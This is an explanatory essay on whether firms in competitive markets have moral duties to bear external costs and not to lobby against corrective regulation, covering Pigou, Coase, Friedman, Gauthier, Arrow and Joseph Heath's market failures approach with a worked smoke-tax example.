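# Do Firms in Competitive Markets Have Duties to Bear Their External Costs and Not to Lobby Against Regulation?

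## What are external costs, and why might markets create duties about them?

An external cost, or externality, is a cost that a transaction imposes on people who are not party to it and that its price does not reflect. For example, a steelworks sells steel to a carmaker at a price that suits both, but its smoke settles on a town that had no part in the sale. Economists have long accepted that such costs can give a government reason to step in. Business ethicists dispute whether they also give the firm itself a duty. That question is harder, and the answer depends partly on why societies let firms pursue profit at all.

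### What competitive markets achieve

The best-known economic argument for letting firms pursue profit is about efficiency, in the sense economists take from Vilfredo Pareto. An economy is Pareto-efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. This is a weak test. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, points out that a society of one dictator and many slaves can pass it, as long as nothing could make the dictator better off and no slave could gain unless another lost. But an economy that fails the test is hard to defend, because somebody could gain at no one's expense. Hammond therefore treats efficiency as necessary for an acceptable economy but far from sufficient.

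According to the first welfare theorem, as stated in Feldman's dictionary entry *Welfare Economics* (1987), a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient if all individuals and firms are selfish price takers. A price taker is a buyer or seller too small to influence the price, and an equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, list further conditions of the model behind the theorem, including a market for every good, no costs of doing business and no externalities. Buyers also need to know what they are buying. A market failure is a breach of one of these conditions that prevents an efficient result.

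Feldman proves, for an economy of firms only, that no rearrangement of production from the market outcome would yield more of one good and no less of any other. If one did, the new total would be worth more than the old one at market prices, so at least one firm would earn more under the new plan. But this is impossible because every firm has already picked its most profitable option.

The last step works only if that firm could have taken the better option by itself. Suppose the firm is a laundry that could get more clean linen out of the same soap if the factory next door made less smoke. The laundry cannot choose that option alone, so there is no contradiction, and efficiency is no longer guaranteed.

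### Smoke and low prices

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou described cases in which one person, while doing a paid service for another, incidentally harms third parties who cannot enforce compensation. One of his examples was factory smoke, which in large towns damaged buildings and vegetables and made people spend more on washing and artificial light. He also described services that benefit people who don't pay for them, such as a lighthouse whose light reaches ships that nobody can conveniently charge.

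Many other uncompensated losses to third parties reach them through prices. When a firm cuts its price, for example, its rivals lose money without having agreed to it. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, credits Jacob Viner with separating the two kinds of effect in 1931. She finds that by the end of the 1960s, theorists of competitive equilibrium had agreed to reserve the word "externality" for effects that bypass the price system. Kenneth Arrow described an externality as a missing market. The town and the steelworks, for example, have no market in which to trade clean air.

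Pecuniary effects do not make a market inefficient. If competition forces a baker who sells 100 loaves a day to drop the price from 3 to 2, the baker loses 100 and the customers gain 100, so nothing is wasted. Smoke damage, by contrast, uses up soap, paint and labour, and whoever decides how much steel to make does not have to count them. The carmaker gains from the extra steel, but perhaps by less than the smoke costs the town.

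Pigou thought that confusing the two did practical damage. Some British towns that owned gasworks held back electric lighting to protect their gas income, and canal owners had used similar arguments against the early railways. He called the reasoning fallacious because buyers gained whatever the old producers lost through lower prices. In 1910 the Board of Trade reasoned the same way and overrode the town of Ardrossan, which had a gas business to protect.

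Pecuniary effects can still be harmful. Endörfer and Larue imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings. When her competitor's blue apples become fashionable, the price of hers collapses and she starves. The market has worked perfectly by the economist's standard, so a theory that bases a firm's duties on efficiency alone will treat Ann's ruin very differently from the town's smoke.

### Eighty units or sixty

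A small example shows how much an external cost can matter. Let demand be P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units buyers take at price P. The demand line also gives the value of each successive unit to its buyer, about 90 for the 10th and 30 for the 70th. Each unit costs the firms 20 to make, including an ordinary return to their owners, and does 20 of damage to the neighbours.

Competition pushes the price down to 20, because any firm that charges more loses its customers to cheaper rivals. At that price buyers take 80 units. But each unit costs 40 when the external cost is included, and only the first 60 are worth that much to anybody. For the other 20, the gap between cost and value grows from zero at the 60th unit to 20 at the 80th, so the total loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 20 × 20 = 200.

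Pigou proposed that the state tax the activity. A tax of 20 a unit raises both the firms' unit cost and the price to 40, and buyers take 60 units. The firms' owners earn their ordinary return with or without the tax, so the table leaves them out.

| | No tax, 80 units | Tax of 20, 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' gain over the price they pay | 3,200 | 1,800 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 1,200 |
| Damage to neighbours | −1,600 | −1,200 |
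| Total | 1,600 | 1,800 |

Producing 80 units is also inefficient in Pareto's sense, because cutting output to 60 could make some people better off and nobody worse off. Buyers lose 1,400 when output falls to 60. The government could give them all 1,200 of the tax revenue, and the neighbours, who suffer 400 less damage, could pay the remaining 200 and still be 200 better off. A real government need not arrange any of these payments, however, and without them the tax leaves buyers poorer.

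In the example, competition passes the firms' saving on to buyers as a low price, so the owners do not gain what the neighbours lose. The efficient amount of damage is 1,200, not zero. The tax makes the firms internalise the external cost, meaning that they have to bear it or take it into account when they decide how much to make. The neighbours still live with the smoke from 60 units, and they receive nothing for it unless the government gives them the tax revenue.

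A tax like this is one form of corrective regulation, which is any law, tax or liability rule meant to correct a market failure. Pigou's examples included the British petrol duty and motor licence, which charged drivers for wear on the roads and paid for road upkeep. To set the rate correctly, the government has to know the total damage that one more unit does to everybody it affects. It also has to know how competitive the market is, since a monopolist would already be selling fewer than 60 units.

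### Bargaining instead of taxing

Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that the usual remedies, such as taxes, often lead to bad results, and he showed that in principle the parties could do without them. In his example, a rancher's third steer destroys $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crop. If the law makes the rancher liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Keeping the steer costs him $3 either way, and he will do so only if it brings in more than it costs.

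The same reasoning applies to the 80 units. If the firms have a legal right to pollute, the neighbours can pay them to produce less. The 70th unit is worth 30 to its buyer and costs 20 to make, a gain of 10, but it does 20 of damage. If the neighbours offer 15 to stop it, everybody can be better off. The 50th unit brings a gain of 30, which is more than the neighbours would pay to avoid 20 of damage, so it is still made. Bargaining therefore reduces output to 60 units. If the neighbours instead have a right to clean air, the firms have to pay them 20 a unit for the damage, the price rises to 40, and buyers again take 60 units. Output is the same in both cases, and only who pays whom changes.

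Medema (2020) gives a careful modern statement of the Coase theorem. If people are rational and transactions cost nothing, resources end up in an efficient use whoever holds the rights at the start. For them to end up in the *same* use, it must also be true, roughly, that a person's wealth neither changes nor limits what he will pay. The example also depends on this unstated assumption.

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. For a whole town affected by smoke, this could easily cost more than the 200 at stake. He named direct government regulation as one alternative for such cases, and he expected the law's initial assignment of rights to matter a good deal when bargaining is costly.

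Coase also held that harm of this sort is reciprocal, which is more awkward for anyone who thinks firms have a duty to pay. A confectioner's machines disturbed the doctor next door, but silencing them would have hurt the confectioner. Coase thought the task was simply "to avoid the more serious harm". If he is right, anyone who describes the firm as the one causing the cost has already taken a side.

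His argument, though, is about which arrangement produces more value. It is compatible with the view that the townspeople had a prior claim to clean air. Efficiency determines how much the firm should produce, 60 units, but not who should pay. To conclude that the firm has a duty to bear the cost, we need a further premise about whose cost it is.

### From efficiency to duty

Taxes and liability rules create legal duties, which courts and agencies can enforce. A moral duty is one that a person or firm would do wrong to ignore, even if no court would enforce it. The economists' argument mostly concerns legal duties. Pigou assumed that industrialists care only about their private return, and he looked to the state for the remedy. He noted exceptions, such as the many English landlords who treated their tenants' improvements to the land fairly without any law to make them. But he wrote that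 nobody could rely on landlords to give up an advantage the law allowed, or the country would not have needed its compensation laws. That is a good reason to have the laws, but it does not show that a landlord who takes the advantage in their absence does nothing wrong.

A firm accused of wrongdoing can offer a justification or an excuse. In the classic account, Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was wrong, while someone who excuses an act admits that it was wrong but denies some or all responsibility for it. For example, a soldier who has killed in battle offers a justification, and a man who has killed by accident offers an excuse.

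Bruno (2022), in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, describes a grocer whom gangsters threaten to beat unless he sacks a good employee. On the standard view, the sacking is wrong, but nobody should blame the grocer. Bruno doubts that wrongness and blame separate so neatly, because threats and ignorance can also affect what a person ought to do. For example, a doctor has one drug that will help a patient a little and two that she cannot tell apart, one of which would cure the patient and the other kill. She ought to prescribe the drug that helps a little, even though one of the others would cure the patient.

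The distinction matters for firms because they often plead necessity. A manager who releases waste into a river may say that treating it would have forced the plant to close. That could mean the closure would have done more harm than the waste, which is a justification. It could also mean that the release was wrong but few people in the manager's place would have acted differently, which is an excuse. If it is only an excuse, the people downstream still have a grievance, and the firm may owe them something.

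If society lets firms pursue profit because competition makes the result efficient, that justification fails wherever prices leave out a cost, so markets might create duties about such costs. The philosopher Joseph Heath develops this idea in his market failures approach, which holds that firms may seek profit but not by creating or exploiting market failures. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his rules for business include minimising negative externalities and not opposing regulation that aims to correct market imperfections.

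The firms in the example break no law by selling 80 units at 20 each, but every unit also costs the neighbours 20. Do the firms have a duty to bear that cost when no law requires it? If a legislature proposes the tax, may they try to stop it?

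## Is it enough to seek profit within the law?

Many economists and corporate lawyers would say that the firms selling 80 units do nothing wrong. In their view, the legislature should tax the smoke if it matters, and until then the managers' job is to make money for the owners. Rauterberg writes in *The Corporation's Place in Society* that the orthodoxy in corporate finance, economics and most of corporate law is that a corporation should aim only to maximise its value to shareholders, within legal limits.

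### Other people's money

The best-known defence of this view is by the economist Milton Friedman. *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) starts from the fact that an executive is employed by the owners, and argues that he should therefore run the business as they wish. Usually they will want as much money as possible within the rules of society, which Friedman took to include both law and "ethical custom". As a private person, the executive may have many other duties, and he can give away part of his salary or refuse to work for certain companies, but the money he spends at work belongs to somebody else.

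Friedman argued that if executives have a "social responsibility" on top of this, it must sometimes require them to act against the owners' interests. One of his examples was spending more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the firm's interests justify. Stockholders may pay for that through lower returns, customers through higher prices or employees through lower wages, and any of them could have given money to the cause themselves. The executive is therefore "in effect imposing taxes" and deciding how to spend the proceeds.

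The word "taxes" is less of an exaggeration than it sounds. Suppose every firm in the earlier example added 20 to its price and gave the money to the neighbours. Buyers would lose 1,400, as they would under Pigou's tax, but no legislature would have voted for the charge. The firms could not safely agree on the increase either, since Rauterberg notes that managers who agree on prices can go to prison under American antitrust law.

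Friedman objected on principle that democracies have parliaments and courts to keep taxes in line with what the public wants. An executive who taxes people for a good cause acts as legislator, administrator and judge at once. Stockholders chose him, directly or indirectly, to look after their interests, and voters cannot remove him.

Friedman also doubted that executives would know what to do. An executive who is good at making and selling steel has no special knowledge of how to stop inflation, and by holding down his own price he might only cause a shortage. Even if he understood the problem, he would have to decide how much cost to impose and what his own firm's fair share was. The stockholders might also sack him, and the customers might leave, as in the example, where a firm that charges 40 while its rivals charge 20 sells nothing.

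Together these points make a good case for a division of labour. Legislators can weigh the smoke against the price of steel, apply one rule to every firm and answer to voters for the result. Managers have a single goal, and owners can judge fairly easily whether they are meeting it. Some people objected that politics was too slow for urgent problems. Friedman replied that they had failed to persuade a majority and now wanted to get their way undemocratically. His reply is strong if the legislature has debated a smoke tax and voted it down, but much weaker if it has never voted on one.

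The argument about other people's money doesn't apply to an owner who spends his own. Friedman said that an individual proprietor has the right to spend his own money on social purposes. So the argument cannot show that the sole owner of a steelworks has no *duty* to pay for the harm his smoke does. If he does have one, it would be odd if he could escape it by hiring a manager.

The argument also assumes that the 20 per unit belongs to the owners or the customers. At 80 units the neighbours bear 1,600 of damage, and they did not vote for that either. A manager who compensates them may be giving away other people's money or paying a debt, depending on who should bear the cost of the smoke, a question Coase's argument left open.

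### A market with no need for morality

In *No Need for Morality*, David Gauthier (1982) made a more radical claim, that morality has no role in a perfectly competitive market. He understood morality as a constraint on the pursuit of self-interest, and thought any constraint needs a justification. The usual justification is that people who all pursue their own gain often end up worse off than they could have been. This doesn't happen in a perfectly competitive market, because each person does as well as he can given what the others do, and nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

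Gauthier also took morality to be impartial, so he considered whether anybody in such a market could complain of unfair treatment, as well as its efficiency. Nobody acts under compulsion, and no single person can affect the prices others face. Since there are no externalities, nobody bears the cost of a deal he did not choose to join. Each person's income equals the value of what he adds to total output. Any other outcome would make at least one person worse off, by taking away a benefit he had paid for or charging him an extra cost. Gauthier concluded that market outcomes are "neither right nor wrong".

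This conclusion covers only how the market works, not what people bring to it. Gauthier held that market arrangements are fair only if the initial conditions are fair. Ann, the apple grower with no savings, could complain about what she started with, but not about the fall in the price of red apples.

Gauthier did not offer the argument as a defence of ordinary business either. He wrote that the early champions of laissez-faire had overlooked that external effects are unavoidable in almost every setting. He called a factory owner who pollutes the air without compensating anyone a "parasite", meaning someone who gains by shifting costs on to others. The owner would still be a parasite if the neighbours paid him to stop, because they would then be paying for his waste disposal. A duty to pay requires a premise like Gauthier's, that the cost is the factory's from the start, whereas Coase had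 treated the harm as reciprocal.

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), Gauthier described morality as arising from market failure. His theory therefore does not excuse the firms that sell 80 units, since their market is one where he thought people need moral constraints. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, Heath criticises Gauthier for not emphasising that real markets can never meet the conditions of perfect competition. This is a little unfair to the 1982 paper, in which Gauthier makes that point plainly.

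### Where the case for profit lapses

In a 2005 clarification, which Marginal Revolution's *What is the social responsibility of business?* (2005) reproduces in part, Friedman, too, wrote that maximising profits is an end from the private point of view but "a means from the social point of view". If so, the case for maximising profits depends on how well it serves society's ends.

The economist Kenneth Arrow helped develop the modern theory of competitive equilibrium, which sets out the conditions a market must meet to be efficient. In a 1973 essay, *Social Responsibility and Economic Efficiency*, he identified two situations in which maximising profit is socially inefficient (quoted at length in Cato and Lutz, 2018, *Kenneth Arrow, moral obligations, and public policies*). One is when firms do not pay for the costs they cause, as with pollution. The other is when the seller knows much more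 about the product than the buyer does, especially about its safety. Arrow held that the classical efficiency arguments for profit do not apply where markets fail and that "it is wrong to obfuscate the issue by invoking them" (quoted in Heath). In both situations he thought it clearly desirable for firms to have some idea of social responsibility.

Arrow's reply removes the efficiency argument for profit in these cases, but it does not prove that firms have a duty. Friedman's points about authority and knowledge remain. Arrow also wrote that the obligation could be "ethical, moral, or legal", but that it needed some definite social institution behind it. A tax is such an institution, so someone could accept everything Arrow said and still leave external costs entirely to the legislature.

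The main reason for firms to do more than obey the law is that laws leave gaps. Heath calls the law "a blunt instrument". One of his examples is a "now fat free" label on a food that never contained any fat. The label is true but misleading, and it would be hard to write a rule that excluded every such claim. Regulators cannot enforce some existing rules, and some penalties are smaller than the profit from breaking the law. Other practices are legal only because legislators have not yet banned them. No majority has approved these practices, so a firm that gives them up does not override a democratic decision. Ethical codes can apply until legislators act.

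Friedman's point about knowledge is also weaker here than in his example of inflation. As Heath observes, managers are usually best placed to tell whether a strategy lowers the firm's costs or merely shifts them to somebody else. The manager of a steelworks knows what comes out of the chimney, but is much less likely to know the total damage to the town or what the firm's share of the remedy should be. Friedman's doubts still have force on those two questions.

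### Paint in the paprika

In 1994, shortly after Hungary privatised its farming and food production, it had a nationwide epidemic of lead poisoning. Heath, who gives no source for the story, reports that doctors and scientists eventually traced it to paprika. Manufacturers had mixed in ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the spice's colour. The practice was so common that officials ordered all the paprika in the country removed and destroyed.

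Buyers could see the colour of the paprika but not the lead, so a producer who added paint had an advantage over one who did not. Heath says this forced other firms to do the same to keep their place in the market. This is an example of Arrow's second situation, in which the seller knows something about safety that the buyer does not.

It does not refute Friedman, however. Elrick and Thies point out that the famous line that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits appears only once in his writings, as the headline of the 1970 article. His full statement, from his book *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), requires a firm to stay within the "rules of the game", which he explained as "open and free competition without deception or fraud". Selling paint as paprika is deception, regardless of what Hungarian food law said at the time. "Open and free competition" presumably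 also excludes price-fixing.

But Friedman did not discuss what his condition implies for deception that is legal, such as the "now fat free" label. If "deception" has its ordinary meaning, a manager who follows his rule has to give up the label and the profit it would bring. This is a beyond-compliance duty, a moral duty that goes further than the law requires. Friedman evidently did not think such honesty taxes the stockholders, presumably because they have no claim to money made by deceiving customers. A critic can then ask why stockholders or customers have any better claim to money saved by dirtying the neighbours' washing.

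Friedman's best answer is probably that a lie is easy to recognise, whereas the right amount of smoke is hard to determine. In the example, the right amount is the smoke from 60 units rather than none, and finding it requires weighing the interests of buyers against those of neighbours. Legislatures exist to make such judgements. This is a good reason for a manager not to choose the town's level of pollution by himself, but a weak reason for him to ignore the 1,600 of damage.

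A seller who knows of a hazard and keeps quiet has not lied, but Friedman's wording does not settle whether he has deceived anyone. Smoke is a clearer case, because it deceives nobody and leaves competition as open as before. "Ethical custom" could in principle restrict such conduct. If a society came to regard uncompensated pollution as indecent, Friedman's executive would have to avoid it. But Friedman did not spell out what custom includes, and since he used pollution as an example of where executives should not go beyond the law, he is unlikely to have expected custom to require much.

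### Who makes the rules

For external costs, then, Friedman relied almost entirely on the law, because he expected democratic institutions to set taxes, as far as possible, according to "the preferences and desires of the public". But firms can spend money to influence those institutions. In a 1972 essay, which Cato and Lutz also quote, Arrow observed that a society pays its judges and police, but that the legal system would disappear if they sold each of their decisions. Markets depend on property rights, which judges and police enforce, so they depend on some decisions not being for sale. They also seem to depend on a legislature not selling its decision about whether to tax smoke.

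Firms can lobby without bribery or dishonesty. A steelmaker can campaign against a smoke tax under its own name and with accurate figures, and Friedman's requirement of "open and free competition without deception or fraud" does not rule that out. If the campaign would cost the owners less than the tax, Friedman's executive seems to have a duty to them to run it. If he wins, he can then justify not paying the neighbours by pointing out that the law does not require it.

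## How could duties follow from the purpose of markets?

Friedman wrote that maximising profit is only a means to an end from society's point of view. If so, perhaps a firm does wrong when it makes money in ways that defeat that end. The philosopher Christopher McMahon worked out an early version of this idea in *Morality and the Invisible Hand* (1981). Joseph Heath gave the theory its current name in *A Market Failures Approach to Business Ethics* (2004) and developed it in a 2007 article, a 2014 essay collection and a systematic 2023 book.

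### Rules from a theorem

McMahon started from the theorem that competitive markets are Pareto-efficient under certain conditions and turned those conditions into rules of conduct. Markets are efficient only if no firm can control the price, so firms should not conspire to restrain trade. Traders also need to know what they are exchanging, so sellers should not lie about their goods or use misleading packaging. McMahon also held that traders must correct each other's mistakes about the properties or market value of what they exchange. A dealer who spotted a valuable painting at a jumble sale would have to tell the stallholder what it was worth. Everyday morality demands far less candour, as von Kriegstein (2016) notes in *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures*.

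McMahon called these rules the "implicit morality of the market". They are hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do if they want a certain result, in this case efficiency. He did not think they were the whole of business ethics. For instance, efficiency might favour letting employers dismiss workers without warning, but common morality could still require one. He also thought the rules were only indirectly relevant to most actual businesses, because real markets never meet the theorem's conditions.

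A steelmaker could agree that McMahon's rules promote efficiency and still ask why he should care about efficiency. Similarly, "If you want to catch the train, leave now" gives someone staying home no reason to hurry. Heath's answer depends on an unusual feature of competition.

### Training and steroids

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), Heath argues that much of morality exists to stop people from pursuing their own interests in ways that leave everybody worse off. He imagines two subway riders who would each rather leave a newspaper on the seat than carry it to a bin. If both litter, each gets a payoff of 1, and if neither does, each gets 2. A rule against littering helps both, although each would gain by being the only one to break it.

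People who organise a competition deliberately put the contestants in this position. The most gifted runner would win a race whether nobody trained or everybody trained for three hours a day, but if everybody trains, they all lose those three hours, and a weaker runner has a reason to try four. Heath gives the example of the film *Chariots of Fire*, in which British college runners have an unspoken agreement not to train much and put pressure on an outsider who breaks it. Their agreement works like the rule against littering, yet the audience sides with the outsider. Heath's explanation is that competitions exist for the benefit of other people, such as spectators, who see better running when the athletes do not cooperate.

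Steroids create the same kind of pressure. Once one athlete takes them, the others have to follow or lose. But steroids damage an athlete's health in the long run, while training usually improves it. Heath calls a competition healthy if the benefits to outsiders outweigh the competitors' losses, and unhealthy otherwise. Motives make no difference, because the runner who trains and the runner who takes steroids both want to win. Rules about how people may try to win keep a competition healthy.

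Two sellers are in much the same position as the runners. Both would earn more if they kept their prices high, but each can win the other's customers by charging less, and antitrust law forbids them to agree not to undercut each other. They lose by competing, but buyers gain, and everyone else in the economy can learn from the resulting prices how scarce things are.

The smoke example shows how such a contest can become unhealthy. Suppose competition drives the price from 40 to 20, so that output rises from 60 units to 80. Buyers gain 1,400 and the firms lose 1,200 of profit, a net gain of 200. But the extra 20 units also do 400 of damage to the neighbours, which turns the gain into a net loss of 200. The firms could still compete to make steel at the lowest total cost, including the damage from smoke, so the example is not an argument for fixing the price at 40.

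### The argument step by step

Heath does not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Ordinary morality forbids people to get ahead by making others worse off, unless they have a good justification.
2. Firms in a competitive market do this to their rivals all the time, for example by taking their customers.
3. The rivals' consent does not justify it. Only the benefits that competition brings to other people do.
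4. Competition reliably brings those benefits only under certain conditions. For example, prices must include all costs, and buyers must know what they are buying.
5. When a benefit is the only justification for suspending a duty, the suspension does not cover conduct that works against that benefit.
6. Therefore a firm may compete for profit, but not by creating or exploiting breaches of those conditions.

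Heath follows the political theorist Arthur Applbaum, who argued that expecting a practice is not the same as consenting to it. People in business may expect rough treatment without having agreed to it the way boxers agree to be hit. Similarly, someone who buys a used car may fully expect the dealer to hide its defects, but this does not give the dealer a right to hide them. Applbaum thought that competitors do harm each other, but that the good of the whole practice may outweigh the harm. Heath agrees, but he admits that the position is "somewhat tricky", because it treats the competitors partly as instruments for other people's benefit.

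The argument depends most on the idea that a suspended duty returns when the reason for suspending it is gone. An ambulance driver may run a red light to reach a patient, but not to get home for lunch. He cannot defend running the light for lunch by saying that he never cared much about patients. Similarly, the steelmaker who does not care about efficiency still relies on a permission to take away other people's livelihoods, and that permission is limited by its purpose whether or not he shares it.

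The argument still has a gap, because it is about what firms may do to their rivals, but the smoke falls on the neighbours. Rivals do have a complaint. A firm that leaves its costs with the neighbours can undercut one that has paid for a cleaner furnace, and Heath notes that this puts pressure on every other firm to do the same. The careful firm then loses customers even though it may be the more efficient producer. The simplest view about the neighbours is that competition never suspended anybody's duties to them. But in that case the basic wrong may be the harm itself, and efficiency may only help determine how much smoke is too much.

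### What firms may and may not do

The 2007 article derives five rules for firms. All but the last have counterparts in the ethics of sport.

| Heath's rule | His reason |
|---|---|
| Do not exploit market failures | Such profits come from shifting costs, from buyers' ignorance or from market power, rather than from serving buyers better or more cheaply |
| Do not cheat | Regulations are moral constraints, not just incentives, so a firm must obey them even when breaking them would pay |
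| Do not game the rules | Complex rules always have loopholes that nobody intended |
| Take the high road when others cheat | If every firm copied its worst rival, the contest would become a race to the bottom |
| Do not oppose rules that correct market failures | A firm that does so helps to make the failure permanent |

Heath illustrates gaming the rules in sport with athletes who don't have asthma but use inhalers to breathe better. Officials do not ban inhalers because they cannot tell these athletes from those who need the medicine. His business example is Enron, the American energy company, whose traders exploited the rules of California's electricity market. Lawyers who reviewed one of the traders' strategies saw only a risk of bad publicity, which arose because the exports might have contributed to a power emergency that the state had declared the day before.

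Heath's rules allow aggressive pricing, tough bargaining and the dismissal of unproductive workers. In his view, a firm does nothing wrong if it ruins a competitor by making the same steel with less coal.

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), Heath added that firms should avoid creating barriers to new competitors or seeking tariffs, since both protect them from rivals who might force their prices down.

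The short version, "do not exploit market failures", is too broad. Von Kriegstein reports two exceptions that the philosopher Wayne Norman pointed out. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly to recover the cost of research, so the law intends the inventor to profit from it. A new firm may also enter an industry because weak competition has kept prices high. It profits from the failure but also helps to end it by undercutting the established firms. Heath has accepted that the slogan was misleading. A better version would presumably judge a firm's strategy by whether it makes the failure better or worse, although this would not account for the patent exception, because a government creates that monopoly to solve another problem.

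*Ethics for Capitalists* (2023) contains Heath's most recent list. According to Mejia and Mass (2024), in *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists*, he now says that firms may freely decide how much to make or buy, what price to charge or pay, and whether to make production more efficient. He also names four duties, one for each main source of market failure:

- avoid anti-competitive practices and use market power with restraint;
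- avoid external costs, or at least minimise them;
- avoid creating or exploiting gaps in what the other side knows;
- avoid conduct that makes it more expensive for people to contract with each other, even if the law allows it.

Mejia and Mass find these formulations more reasonable than the earlier ones. The rule against opposing corrective regulation is not among the four, and the book does not cover the relationship between firms and the state.

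### Trying to win

None of this requires a firm to aim at the good of society. According to the philosopher of sport Warren Fraleigh, the players' aims in a good contest are consistent with the contest's purpose but need not be identical to it. Heath applies this to business, arguing that a manager may think only about profit as long as his methods are compatible with the efficient use of resources.

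Von Kriegstein explains why the two aims should differ. Suppose somebody organises a football tournament to entertain a crowd. If the players try to be entertaining rather than to win, the matches will probably be dull. Similarly, corporations may exist to benefit the public, but they do this by competing, and a manager who puts the performance of the whole economy first will compete less well. Friedman could have agreed with nearly all of this. His worry about executives who try to cure inflation on their own doesn't apply here, because Heath doesn't ask them to.

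However, the manager's aim cannot be completely separate from the market's purpose. A striker can usually rely on the referee and the rule book, but Heath's theory matters most where the law has gaps. There, the manager has to know what the market is for to see that a profitable plan defeats that purpose. He can set the price of steel without thinking about efficiency, but he has to think about it when he decides what to do about the smoke.

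### Who has the duty?

Heath originally presented his rules as part of a professional code for managers. In his account, people need professionals when they must trust an expert whose work they cannot judge. Most shareholders cannot properly assess the manager who runs their company, just as most patients cannot assess a heart surgeon.

Von Kriegstein accepts the rules but objects to this way of deriving them. He argues that the shareholders' ignorance explains why a manager owes them loyalty, but not why the manager owes anything to the public, since the manager is not the public's agent.

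Von Kriegstein therefore places the duty on the shareholders. The market is supposed to turn their pursuit of self-interest into an efficient result, so they must pursue it in a way compatible with that result. Managers inherit the duty through what the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster called the *nemo dat* principle, after the Latin for "nobody gives what he does not have". Under this principle, a person cannot ethically hire somebody else to do what he could not ethically do himself. If the owner of a steelworks may not profit by making the town bear his costs, he cannot give a manager permission to do it for him.

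This directly answers Friedman's argument about other people's money. Friedman's executive had to choose between a social cause and loyalty to the owners. Von Kriegstein sees no conflict, because he thinks loyalty covers only the owners' legitimate interests. A manager who says that he exploited a market failure for the shareholders' sake is in effect calling them crooks, and if they are crooks, he has a reason to resign. Von Kriegstein thinks that most of them are not, but he offers little evidence, and a 2013 study he cites, by Wesley and Ndofor, suggests that stock markets are indifferent even to known ethical violations. Shareholders' indifference would not cancel the duty, but it would make managers less likely to act on it.

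Many shareholders know too little about a company to tell whether it exploits market failures. Von Kriegstein replies that they can rely on managers to protect them from doing wrong, just as they rely on managers to look after their investment. He leaves open how closely shareholders have to watch the people who act for them.

In the smoke example, the low price mainly benefits buyers rather than shareholders. Endörfer and Larue point out that markets would still be inefficient if managers behaved perfectly but everyone else kept exploiting market failures. So a theory based on efficiency cannot easily limit its duties to managers.

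Forrester (2024), in *The Generalized Market Failures Approach*, extends the duty to everyone who takes part in a market, including consumers, investors and workers. They may seek whatever gain they can, as long as they do not take advantage of market failures. Forrester says a person can comply either by avoiding the transaction or by going ahead and compensating the people it harms. In the smoke example, a buyer could pay the neighbours 20 for each unit. If all buyers did so, they would want only 60 units, and the neighbours would be fully compensated for the remaining damage. But if the firms also paid 20, the neighbours would receive twice what they had lost. The duty therefore has to be divided between buyers and firms, and Forrester discusses how to do this at some length.

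He applies the theory to carbon offsets, chief executives' pay, occupational licensing and the reparations that white Americans owe to black Americans, and he treats this range as evidence for the theory. The reparations case could equally make a reader doubt it. Most people who believe in reparations think that black Americans suffered a grave injustice, and it would be strange if the main thing wrong with that injustice were that it made markets inefficient.

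Forrester's view is compatible with von Kriegstein's, because if everybody in a market has the duty, then shareholders have it too, and their managers inherit it. Heath also seems to have moved toward a view that covers everybody in a market. His earlier work was mainly about managers, but Mejia and Mass describe his 2023 book as a guide for any economic actor.

### Is efficiency the point?

Cohen and Peterson (2019), in *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach*, accept that markets have an ethical justification, since it is good to satisfy consumers' preferences. But they regard this justification as consequentialist, meaning that it appeals to good results, which can conflict with other moral considerations. They conclude that business ethics should weigh the benefits of markets against everything else that matters, and that Heath's rules are too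 narrow. They also warn that treating every social problem as an economic one may lead people to take other values less seriously.

Heath had tried to avoid this sort of weighing. In his 2014 book he wrote that a competitive economy brings not only utilitarian gains, in which some people win and others lose, but Pareto improvements, in which at least one person gains and nobody loses. He calls his broader theory "minimally controversial contractualism" (quoted in Endörfer and Larue). Contractualists justify institutions by terms that people could reasonably accept, and hardly anybody would object to a change from which nobody loses.

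Very few real changes are like that, as Heath conceded in the same book. The tax on smoke, for example, leaves buyers poorer unless somebody compensates them. Economists call such a tax a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, which means the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, even if they never do. Heath's rules would raise the price of steel in much the same way, so they too would usually create some losers. This supports Cohen and Peterson, because a total gain of 200 is a good reason to act but doesn't automatically override all other reasons.

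A defender of Heath could apply the test to the system as a whole. Most people probably do better over a lifetime in an economy where firms obey efficient rules, even if some of those rules make their steel more expensive. This is plausible for the buyers of steel, but not for Ann, the apple grower who starves when the price of red apples collapses. Heath holds that the benefits of competition outweigh the harm to its losers. Endörfer and Larue reply that Ann's market was efficient before the price fell and is efficient afterwards, so there is no gain in efficiency to outweigh her death. A state could save her by redistributing wealth without interfering with prices. But then other people would have to lose something for her sake, so the defender could no longer claim that the system produces gains without losers.

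Lying is an awkward case for Heath. According to Mejia and Mass, he argues in the 2023 book that dishonesty in sales is permissible unless it damages trust so badly that buyers and sellers stop dealing with each other. They object that a customer who has been lied to has a complaint even if the market works as well as before. McMahon had earlier started from the same theorem and required sellers to correct their customers' mistakes. Heath's position also seems to leave sellers freer to lie than Friedman's does, since Friedman demanded competition without deception or fraud. If two careful philosophers can derive such different rules from the same purpose, the purpose alone probably does not determine the rules.

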